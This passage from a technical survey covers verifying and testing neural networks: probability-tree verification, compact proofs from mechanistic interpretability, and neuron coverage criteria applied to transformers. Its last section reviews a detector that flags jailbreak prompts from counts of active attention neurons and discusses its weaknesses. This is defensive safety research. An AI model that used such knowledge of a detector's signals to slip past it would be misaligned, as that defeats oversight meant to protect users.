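The tree can leave out a large part of the probability. If every step only just reached the threshold, five steps at $\alpha = 0.8$ would keep $0.8^5$, or 33%, of the probability, and ten steps at $\alpha = 0.6$ would keep 0.6%. The trees may keep more, because the last token added often takes the total well past the threshold, or less, if $k$ stops the process early. In the readability example, the low result may mainly reflect how little of the text the tree covers. The gender results are also less clear than they look, because the difference between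 3.65% and 0.30% is small compared with what the tree may leave out.

In a check with Gemma-2B and two new tokens, removing the practical limit on $k$ increased the tree from 499 to 9,637 states but changed the result only from 0.004 to 0.005. Errors from leaving out tokens should grow with the length of the text, so this is weak evidence that the limit has little effect at five or ten tokens.

Random sampling is a serious alternative to exact verification. For Mistral-7B, building the tree took more than six hours, and building and checking the formal model took about seven more. Generating 50,000 random continuations of five tokens would take 250,000 runs of the network, about as many as the tree has states. These samples would estimate a probability near 3.65% to within about 0.2 percentage points, without excluding any tokens. The tree has no sampling error, but leaving out tokens may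 cause a much larger error than sampling would.

LLMCHECKER does not analyze the network's internals, so it can be used on models with self-attention. But each result holds for only one prompt. When Gross and colleagues replaced "player" with similar words, the probability of male-leaning text changed considerably. It was higher for "athlete" and "champ" than for "contestant" and "jock".

### Shorter proofs from knowledge of the mechanism

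The hardness theorems concern all transformers of a given kind, but a particular trained network may have a structure that makes it easier to verify. *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) tested this on a task small enough to check completely. Mechanistic interpretability means working out a network's learned algorithm from its weights.

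The networks read four numbers from 0 to 63 and output the largest. Each has one attention layer with one head, vectors of length 32, and no feed-forward part or layer normalisation. The researchers trained 151 of them from different random starting points. The goal is to prove a lower bound on accuracy over all possible inputs, which is a much broader guarantee than a certified radius around one input.

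The head has learned to attend more to larger numbers and to copy the number it attends to. It puts about 3.4 times as much weight on each number as on the next smaller one, and the order of the numbers hardly matters.

The longest proof uses none of this and runs the network on all $64^4$ inputs, nearly 17 million. A much shorter one uses the fact that attention takes a weighted average. Suppose the input is 5, 17, 40, 23. The largest number is 40, and 23 matters because the network reads its answer from the last position. The other two numbers are distractors. In this architecture, a mixture of two distractors can't do more harm than the worse of them does alone. If the network is right on all the simpler versions of an input, such as 5, 5, 40, 23 and 17, 17, 40, 23, it must also be right on the input itself, so the proof only has to cover inputs with at most three different numbers.

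Even shorter proofs use the details of the learned algorithm, for example by replacing the table of attention scores with a simple function of the attended number. Wherever the simplification differs from the network, the proof has to assume the worst possible effect. Gross and colleagues measured the length of a proof by the arithmetic operations needed to compute the bound:

| Proof | Operations | Guaranteed accuracy, average |
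|---|---|---|
| Run every input | $2^{47}$ | 99.9% |
| At most three different numbers | $2^{25}$ | 95.3% |
| Details of the algorithm as well | $2^{21}$ | 70.2% |
| The same, with cruder handling of sums | $2^{21}$ | 34.9% |

The second proof is about four million times shorter than the first and loses less than five percentage points. Constructing it takes little knowledge of the learned algorithm, since it relies mostly on the architecture. Each extra number in the input multiplies the runs needed to test every input by 64, while the computation for the second proof grows only with the square of the input's length.

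Using the details reduces computation by only another factor of 16 and lowers the guaranteed accuracy by 25 points. The reduction in computation would be greater with a larger vocabulary, because the computation needed for the second proof grows with the cube of the vocabulary size, while that for the third grows only with its square.

In the last row, changing one step of the proof is enough to double the guaranteed accuracy. When two terms in a sum depend on the same number, a crude proof bounds each term separately, as interval arithmetic does. The better proof first moves the average part of one term into the other, so that less is left to vary separately.

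The same kind of error limits the method as a whole. The table of attention scores is the product of several matrices, and a simple approximation of the whole product works well. When Gross and colleagues approximated each matrix separately, each error was small, but assuming the worst about how the errors combine gave a useless bound. The real errors largely cancel, and they could not find a short argument for why. They suspect that there is often no such argument. If so, proofs for deeper networks would have to be either very long or very loose, even if people understood the main algorithm perfectly.

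## Neuron coverage as a measure of testing

No proof method works on large transformers yet, so people have to rely on tests and need a way to judge how thorough those tests are. Neuron coverage is meant to measure this. It offers no guarantee, and its supporters claim only that test suites with higher coverage tend to find more faults. Researchers can test that claim experimentally.

### From lines of code to neurons

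Programmers measure code coverage by recording which lines of a program run during its tests. Suppose a program crashes only when its input is one number out of four billion. Random tests will almost certainly miss the crash, but a coverage report will show that the lines for that case never ran, so the programmer knows which code to check.

Code coverage is useless for neural networks, because every input goes through the same matrix multiplications. On most of the systems that Pei, Cao and colleagues (2017), in *DeepXplore*, tested, one random input was enough to run 100% of the code. The same kind of input activated fewer than 10% of the neurons, so they counted neurons instead. Let $a(n,x)$ be the output of neuron $n$ on input $x$, $N$ the set of neurons, $T$ the test suite and $t$ a threshold. Neuron coverage (NC) is then

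$$\text{NC} = \frac{|\{n \in N : a(n,x) > t \text{ for some } x \in T\}|}{|N|}$$

*A Survey of Safety and Trustworthiness of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) calls neuron coverage the counterpart of statement coverage and notes that it suits ReLU networks best. A ReLU unit that outputs zero has no effect on later layers, so it makes some sense to say the test did not use the unit.

The analogy is weaker than it looks. Pei and colleagues imagine an image classifier with one neuron that detects noses and another that detects the colour red. A picture of a clown activates both, and the network might mistake the clown for a car, but random tests are unlikely to include a clown. Neuron coverage would not reveal this gap either, because separate images of an ordinary face and a red car would cover both neurons without activating them at the same time.

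DeepXplore found thousands of errors in 15 networks. But it searched both for inputs that raised coverage and for inputs on which several networks disagreed, so its success doesn't show that coverage helped. Pei and colleagues say that high coverage alone may not find many errors.

### Finer criteria

Most of the refinements come from DeepGauge, a testing framework from 2018. It records the lowest and highest value of each neuron on the training data, $\text{low}_n$ and $\text{high}_n$, and divides the range between them into $k$ equal sections. K-multisection neuron coverage (KMNC) is the share of all these sections that the tests reach:

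$$\text{KMNC} = \frac{\sum_{n \in N} (\text{sections of } n \text{ that the tests reach})}{k\,|N|}$$

Two other criteria count values outside the range. If $U$ is the set of neurons that some test pushes above $\text{high}_n$, and $L$ the set that some test pushes below $\text{low}_n$, then neuron boundary coverage (NBC) and strong neuron activation coverage (SNAC) are

$$\text{NBC} = \frac{|U| + |L|}{2\,|N|} \qquad\qquad \text{SNAC} = \frac{|U|}{|N|}$$

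Suppose a network has a single neuron with a training range of 0 to 2, and four tests give it the values 0.3, 0.4, 1.7 and 2.5. With $k = 4$, the tests reach two of the four sections, 0 to 0.5 and 1.5 to 2, so KMNC is 50%. One value is above the training range and none is below the range, so SNAC is 100% and NBC is 50%.

Top-k neuron coverage (TKNC) is the share of neurons that are among the $k$ most active in their layer on at least one test. A related measure, TKNP, counts the different patterns of top neurons that the tests produce across all layers.

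In 2023, Yuan, Pang and Wang proposed neural coverage (NLC), which has no threshold or sections. It uses the covariance of each pair of neurons in a layer, which measures how far their outputs vary together over the test suite. For layers $l$ with $m_l$ neurons each,

$$\text{NLC} = \sum_l \frac{1}{m_l^2} \sum_{i=1}^{m_l}\sum_{j=1}^{m_l} |\text{cov}(n_i, n_j)|$$

Kim, Humbatova and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting "Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing"*, argue that NLC isn't a coverage measure because adding tests can lower it. If two tests give a neuron the values 10 and −10, the variance is 100. Adding two tests with the values 5 and −5 reduces it to 62.5, even though no tests were removed. NLC also has no maximum, so a developer can't tell when to stop adding tests.

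As a remedy, Yuan and colleagues ignore any test that would lower the score, a method others call NLC+. The score then depends on the order of the tests. In the example, it ends at 100 if the large values come first and at 62.5 if the small ones do. When Kim and colleagues shuffled the same ImageNet test images 20 times, the lowest score was up to 10.42% below the highest. They also found that the last layer contributed more than 89% of the total in every network they tried, so the score gives very little information about the other layers.

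Causal coverage (CC) measures the fraction of connections between neurons in adjacent layers along which the recorded activations show an effect. It treats the network as a graph with an edge for each connection. For each edge, it scales down the influence of the other neurons that feed into the same target, then uses a statistical independence test to decide whether there is an effect. If $E$ is the set of all edges and $\hat{E}$ the set that the tests reveal, the coverage is $|E \cap \hat{E}|/|E|$.

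### The record on convolutional networks

Researchers had serious doubts about neuron coverage before anyone tried it on a transformer. In *Is Neuron Coverage a Meaningful Measure for Testing Deep Neural Networks?*, Harel-Canada, Wang and colleagues (2020) tested the measure most directly. They took existing algorithms that search for adversarial inputs and added a term that rewards activating more neurons, so they could raise coverage deliberately and see how the tests changed. Test suites with higher coverage found fewer defects. Their inputs also looked less natural, and the network's predictions on them were more skewed toward particular classes.

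In *Correlations between Deep Neural Network Model Coverage Criteria and Model Quality* (2020), Yan, Tao and colleagues studied whether retraining a network on tests from a coverage-guided search improves it. According to *Revisiting Neuron Coverage Metrics and Quality of Deep Neural Networks* (2022), they found that quality did not rise along with coverage, and that the coverage-guided search was less effective than a standard gradient-based search.

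*Structural Coverage Criteria for Neural Networks Could Be Misleading* (2019) offers an explanation for the earlier successes. When a criterion divides the space of activations finely, adversarial inputs are found almost everywhere in it, while natural inputs are sparse. A search that moves away from natural inputs will therefore find errors in nearly any direction. The successes probably came from the search for adversarial inputs rather than from the high coverage it happened to reach.

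Nearly full basic neuron coverage is also easy to reach. *Towards Improved Testing For Deep Learning* (2019) cites experiments in which 25 random inputs reached nearly 100%, and adds that faulty behaviour still appeared afterwards. DeepXplore gives a figure of under 10% for one input, but the two results may be compatible, because the threshold has a large effect on coverage and different inputs activate different neurons.

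If neuron coverage is a poor guide for testing transformers, self-attention is not necessarily the reason. A fair comparison would test whether coverage criteria do any worse on transformers than they did on image classifiers.

### What counts as a neuron in a transformer

To compute any of these criteria on a transformer, you first have to decide which numbers count as neurons. The units between the two linear maps of the feed-forward part are the obvious candidates because they look just like the units of older networks, but attention has no obvious equivalent.

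*Antidote or Placebo?* (Ren, Song and colleagues, 2026) counts four sets of outputs in each block: the combined outputs of the attention heads, those outputs after the linear map that follows, the middle units of the feed-forward part, and the feed-forward part's final output. Ren, Song and colleagues leave out queries, keys and values because they consider these intermediate quantities, but suggest that future criteria should include them. *Understanding the Effectiveness of Coverage Criteria for Large Language Models* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2024) measures coverage separately on the outputs of the attention layers and the feed-forward layers.

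The choice matters because the individual numbers in a head's output are partly arbitrary. A head averages value vectors and then multiplies the result by an output matrix. One could replace two entries of every value vector with their sum and difference, and change the output matrix to undo this. The network would compute the same function, but its head outputs would change, and their coverage could too. One can't mix ReLU units this way, because ReLU acts on each separately. State and transition coverage depend less on individual entries because they group whole hidden states.

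The next problem is that each unit has a value for every token, so its coverage depends on how the analyst reduces those values to one. Suppose a text has two tokens, and a unit's value is 0.9 on the first and 0.0 on the second. With a threshold of 0.5, the unit counts as covered if the analyst takes the maximum over tokens, but not if the analyst takes the mean, which is 0.45, or uses only the last token.

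Ren and colleagues use the mean, by analogy with convolutional networks, where testers commonly average a filter's output over all positions in an image. The mean hides brief activity, since a unit that outputs 0.9 on one token out of 30 and 0 on the rest has a mean of 0.03. Using the mean probably also makes the range-based criteria sensitive to length. Averages over a few tokens vary more than averages over many, so short texts are more likely to fall outside the range. The maximum has the opposite problem, because a longer text gives each unit more chances to cross the threshold.

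Zhou and colleagues measure coverage at the last token of the prompt, because in a decoder it is the only prompt token that can attend to the whole prompt. They also measured coverage at the generated tokens. In the three larger models, the difference in coverage between types of prompt shrank as the models generated more text, so they recommend measuring coverage before generation begins.

Thresholds are also hard to transfer. Zhou and colleagues set the threshold for neuron coverage (NC) at 0.1 for the smallest of their four models and at 50 for the largest, because the models' activations differ so much in size. Therefore, 60% coverage on one model can't be compared with 60% on another.

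### What the criteria cost

NC needs one bit of memory per neuron and one comparison per neuron for each input, so it adds little computation to running the model. NLC needs a number for every pair of neurons in a layer, or 16.8 million numbers for a layer of 4,096 neurons. Other criteria count combinations of several neurons or paths through several layers. The number of these combinations and paths grows exponentially, and Ren and colleagues rule out such criteria for transformers.

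Zhou and colleagues also rule out KMNC, NBC and SNAC as too slow, because finding each neuron's range means running the model on all its training data. The hidden states for 8,000 prompts, which they estimate make up only 0.0002% of the training data, took up 5.2 terabytes. An analyst could avoid storing them by keeping only the lowest and highest values seen for each neuron, but would still have to run the model on all the data. They also exclude causal coverage, which takes hundreds of times longer to run than NC.

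Ren and colleagues use all four criteria. They limit causal coverage to three layers and take the ranges from the data they used to fine-tune the models (train them further for a particular task). This takes much less computation, but a value outside the range is then unusual only for the task, and the model may have produced it many times during its original training.

Ren and colleagues' results suggest that the ranges came from a sample of only about 5,000 texts. If the sample and the test suite each hold 5,000 texts of the same kind, a neuron's highest value is equally likely to fall in either, so SNAC should be about 0.5 even if nothing in the suite is unusual. On unaltered test texts, they measured 0.451 for Llama-2, 0.499 for BERT and 0.498 for T5. If the ranges had come from 120,000 texts, SNAC should have been about 0.04.

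### Errors or just new inputs?

Ren and colleagues ran the broadest study of neuron coverage on language models so far. It covers encoder-only, decoder-only and encoder–decoder models, with detailed results for one model of each type: BERT (110 million parameters), Llama-2 (7 billion) and T5 (220 million), which uses an encoder to process the input and a decoder to generate the output. Four of the six tasks are classification: sorting news by topic, judging sentiment, recognising questions with the same meaning, and deciding whether one sentence follows from another. The other two are translation and summarisation. Ren and colleagues fine-tuned each model five times per task and averaged the results.

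The central experiment tests whether coverage changes when inputs cause errors. For the classification tasks, it starts with 5,000 texts that the model classifies correctly, then adds 5,000 slightly altered versions that the model misclassifies. Coverage rose under nearly every criterion, but the NLC score fell. Earlier studies often concluded from this kind of result alone that coverage detects faults.

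Ren and colleagues added a control. They made another 5,000 altered versions with the same kinds of small edit, but kept only those that left the model's answer unchanged. If coverage responds to errors, the error-causing versions should raise it clearly more than this harmless noise does. The table gives the increase over the original 5,000 texts, with coverage on a scale from 0 to 1:

| Model type | Added texts | NC, threshold 0.75 | KMNC, 100 sections | NBC | SNAC | CC |
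|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decoder-only | harmless noise | 0.019 | 0.038 | 0.216 | 0.218 | 0.001 |
| Decoder-only | errors | 0.041 | 0.042 | 0.221 | 0.226 | 0.006 |
| Encoder-only | harmless noise | 0.024 | 0.028 | 0.193 | 0.194 | 0.007 |
| Encoder-only | errors | 0.026 | 0.029 | 0.198 | 0.201 | 0.010 |
| Encoder–decoder | harmless noise | 0.028 | 0.042 | 0.208 | 0.206 | 0.005 |
| Encoder–decoder | errors | 0.030 | 0.044 | 0.199 | 0.209 | 0.006 |

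On decoder-only models, NBC rose by 0.221 with errors and by 0.216 with noise, so noise accounts for about 98% of the increase. On encoder–decoder models, noise raised NBC more than errors did.

Much of the increase may come simply from having more texts. If the ranges were computed from 5,000 texts, doubling the suite by adding texts of the same kind should raise SNAC from one half to two thirds, an increase of 0.17. The measured increases are 0.19 to 0.23.

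The average advantage of errors over noise is tiny. Ren and colleagues summarise it as 0.32%, but they also give 0.28% in the text, and the published table works out at about 0.23 percentage points. The advantage is probably not pure chance, since it was statistically significant in 16 of the 26 cases they could test. But texts that cause errors may also contain slightly heavier edits than texts that don't, and that alone could produce a difference this small.

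Two criteria are partial exceptions to the average over all criteria. On decoder-only models, errors raised NC at the highest threshold more than twice as much as noise did, and raised causal coverage six times as much. Both increases are small in absolute terms, and neither pattern is nearly as strong in the other model types.

Some criteria were already at or near their maximum on the original texts. On BERT, NC was 1.000 with a threshold of 0.25 and 0.999 with a threshold of 0.5. Only the threshold of 0.75 left a noticeable gap, with coverage of 0.830 before the errors and between 0.852 and 0.864 after them. Researchers had seen the same saturation on image classifiers.

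One can object that the control is too strict. In ordinary software, a failing test and a passing test often run the same lines, yet developers still use code coverage. Kim and colleagues make a similar point about an earlier study that expected error-causing images to score higher than ordinary ones. A suite of only odd cases may find many faults and still leave most of the network's normal behaviour untested.

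Altered images that don't change a network's answers can also be useful tests. Kim and colleagues made 101 faulty variants of an image classifier and counted how many each test suite exposed. The ordinary test images exposed 44, and altered versions that had not changed the original network's answers exposed 46. The difference is too small to show that the altered images are better tests.

Neuron coverage goes up by almost as much when a test suite contains new texts without errors as when it contains the same number with errors. This removes the main evidence people had offered for coverage, which was that it goes up when a suite contains errors, but it doesn't prove that coverage is meaningless.

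### Diversity and class balance

Coverage did better as a measure of variety. Ren and colleagues compared the 5,000 original texts with two sets of altered copies, one of 5,000 and one larger, both made from the same small subset of the originals (the paper gives its size as both 100 and 500 texts). They expected coverage to be highest for the originals, lower for the larger set of copies and lowest for the smaller set. On the classification tasks, coverage followed this order in 26 of 33 configurations, each combining one model with one setting of one coverage criterion. Random scores would produce this order in five or six.

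NBC, SNAC and causal coverage ranked the three sets in the expected order every time. On Llama-2, for instance, their NBC scores were 0.450, 0.362 and 0.263. NC failed mostly at low thresholds, because nearly every set then reached full coverage. NLC and NLC+ got the order right in only three of six cases. The two generation tasks added 18 successes in 22 configurations, for a total of 44 in 55 (the paper prints 56).

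Kim and colleagues question the expected order, which Ren and colleagues adopted from Yuan and colleagues. They compared the distribution of an image classifier's activations on the full test set with the distribution on noisy copies of 100 images. The two distributions were almost identical when the 100 images were picked at random, but the difference was nearly 200 times as large when the images all came from one cluster of similar images. So noisy copies of a few inputs can produce very diverse activations, and a criterion that ranks them highly isn't necessarily wrong.

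The next experiment tested the effect of class balance by comparing 2,500 texts from one class, 5,000 from the same class, and 5,000 split evenly between two classes. Scores rose in that order in 30 of 33 configurations. For most criteria, the second set could not score lower than the first, because it contains the first and adding texts can lower only NLC and NLC+. The comparison between the two larger sets is more informative. On BERT, NC at the highest threshold was 0.675 for one class and 0.830 for two.

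Coverage would be useful here mainly for texts without labels, since someone who has the labels could count the classes. Ren and colleagues propose using it to choose which texts to send to human annotators. That would make sense only if coverage worked better than ways of measuring variety that need less computation, such as clustering the texts by their final hidden states, and they did not compare it with any of these. In their study, the criteria worked about equally well on models from 110 million to 7 billion parameters.

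### Using coverage to guide the search for errors

Ordinary software testers often use coverage to generate tests. A program changes existing inputs at random and keeps any changed input that reaches new code, so that later changes can build on it. Ren and colleagues did the same with text, starting from 1,000 examples and generating 10,000 new ones. They counted how many of these made the classifiers change their answers:

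| Guidance | Error-causing texts out of 10,000 | Time for coverage, in seconds |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1,589 | – |
| NC | 1,604 | 97 |
| NBC | 1,815 | 115 |
| SNAC | 1,801 | 157 |
| All three | 2,045 | 265 |

The abstract says that guidance produces 4.56% more adversarial samples, but the introduction says 3.35%. The table supports the abstract's figure, which is the difference in percentage points between 20.45% and 15.89%. In relative terms, the three criteria together found 29% more errors. No pair of rows in the table gives 3.35, which may be left over from an earlier draft.

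Guidance by NC alone found 15 more errors than no guidance, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The larger gains may come from extra edits to the texts. As Ren and colleagues describe it, the unguided method changes only the original texts, whereas the guided method also changes texts it has already changed. Its texts therefore accumulate more edits, and a heavily edited text is more likely to change the model's answer, regardless of neuron coverage.

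This would also explain the pattern in the table. NC is nearly saturated, so it keeps few changed texts, and the result is close to random. When the three criteria are combined, a text is kept if any one of them rises, so edits accumulate fastest. A fairer baseline would keep changed texts at random, at the same rate as the guided method.

The comparison also gives both methods the same number of texts rather than the same amount of time. At the unguided success rate, finding another 456 errors would take about 2,870 more random texts. A classifier the size of BERT could probably process those in much less than the 265 seconds that the coverage calculations take.

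On the generation tasks, unguided changes lowered BLEU, a score for how closely the output matches a reference text, by 7.11%. Changes guided by all three criteria lowered it by 10.65% and took about 7,700 seconds. Again, heavier edits could explain some or all of the difference.

### Jailbreaks and counts of active neurons

Zhou and colleagues reached a much more favourable conclusion. They studied jailbreaks (disguised harmful requests) on four models with between 125 million and 27 billion parameters. Their base suite contains 1,500 ordinary prompts. They added 500 prompts of one kind at a time and measured how much coverage grew. With NC on the attention layers, the relative increases were:

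| Model | Paraphrases of ordinary prompts | Openly harmful prompts | Jailbreaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| OPT-125M | 1.9% | 3.6% | 7.9% |
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | 3.2% | 10.4% | 18.9% |
| Pythia-12B | 4.8% | 7.5% | 24.1% |
| Gemma-2-27B-it | 2.7% | 3.4% | 10.1% |

Jailbreaks raised coverage most in every model. With jailbreaks, NC grew by an average of 15.2% in the attention layers but only 3.0% in the feed-forward layers. This favours measuring attention outputs, even if their individual entries are arbitrary.

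Not every criterion could distinguish between types of prompt. TKNP used only the strongest neuron in each layer, yet it gave nearly every prompt its own pattern in the attention layers, so the number of patterns mostly reflected the number of prompts. On Llama-2, the 1,500 ordinary prompts produced 1,500 patterns, and 500 paraphrases added another 495.

The best-known result is a detector that tells ordinary prompts from jailbreaks with an average accuracy of 93.61%. It counts the active neurons in each block's attention layer at the last token of the prompt, which gives 12 numbers for OPT-125M. Zhou and colleagues trained a small neural network with four hidden layers to classify prompts from these counts, using 2,500 ordinary prompts and 2,500 jailbreaks.

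| Model | Ordinary prompts, same source as in training | Ordinary questions, new source | Jailbreaks, same source | Average over six sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPT-125M | 97.0% | 95.5% | 91.4% | 95.2% |
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | 95.6% | 91.4% | 97.0% | 93.9% |
| Pythia-12B | 94.6% | 82.1% | 99.4% | 91.7% |

Accuracy ranged from 77% to 100% on three further sets of jailbreaks, made by methods that were not in the training data. The best competing method on Llama-2, which assigns each prompt to the nearest cluster of hidden states, averaged 76.8%.

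The detector would be less useful in practice than these accuracies suggest. On Llama-2, it wrongly flagged about 9% of the ordinary questions from the new source. Among 1,000 prompts containing 10 jailbreaks, it would raise about 85 false alarms.

The detector also doesn't measure coverage in the usual sense. Coverage is measured over a whole test suite, and a new test raises it only by activating neurons that no other test has activated. The detector classifies one prompt at a time. It counts the active neurons, regardless of which ones they are, and learns from labelled examples which counts indicate a jailbreak. It could learn that jailbreaks activate *fewer* neurons in some block. Its accuracy shows that activations contain information about the type of prompt, which the Markov models built from hidden states had also shown.

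In another experiment, which is closer to real coverage, Zhou and colleagues measured how much each prompt would increase the coverage of the base suite, and treated prompts above a threshold as worth testing first. This separated 500 jailbreaks from 500 paraphrases with 84% to 91% accuracy, depending on the model. However, the threshold was the average increase for those same paraphrases, so the test wasn't fully independent.

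Both experiments lack a control like the harmless noise in Ren and colleagues' study. Jailbreaks differ from the ordinary prompts in at least three ways: they contain harmful requests, they use strange wording or elaborate instructions, and they come from a different dataset. The openly harmful prompts raised coverage much less than jailbreaks did, so harmful content can't fully explain the jailbreaks' higher coverage.

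The unusual wording seems a more likely explanation. The effect appears even in OPT and Pythia, which had no safety training for a jailbreak to defeat, and Zhou and colleagues suggest unusual templates as a possible reason. The paraphrases can't test this explanation because they repeat requests already in the base suite. The labels don't help either, since they record where a prompt came from rather than whether the model gave a harmful answer.

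The two studies therefore don't contradict each other. Ren and colleagues compared inputs that were nearly alike except that some caused errors, and found almost no difference in coverage. Zhou and colleagues compared inputs that differed in many ways, and found a large difference in coverage. Both results make sense if coverage responds mainly to unfamiliar text. Putting harmless requests into the same jailbreak templates would test this. If these raised coverage as much as the real jailbreaks did, coverage would be responding to the template rather than to the harmfulness of the request.
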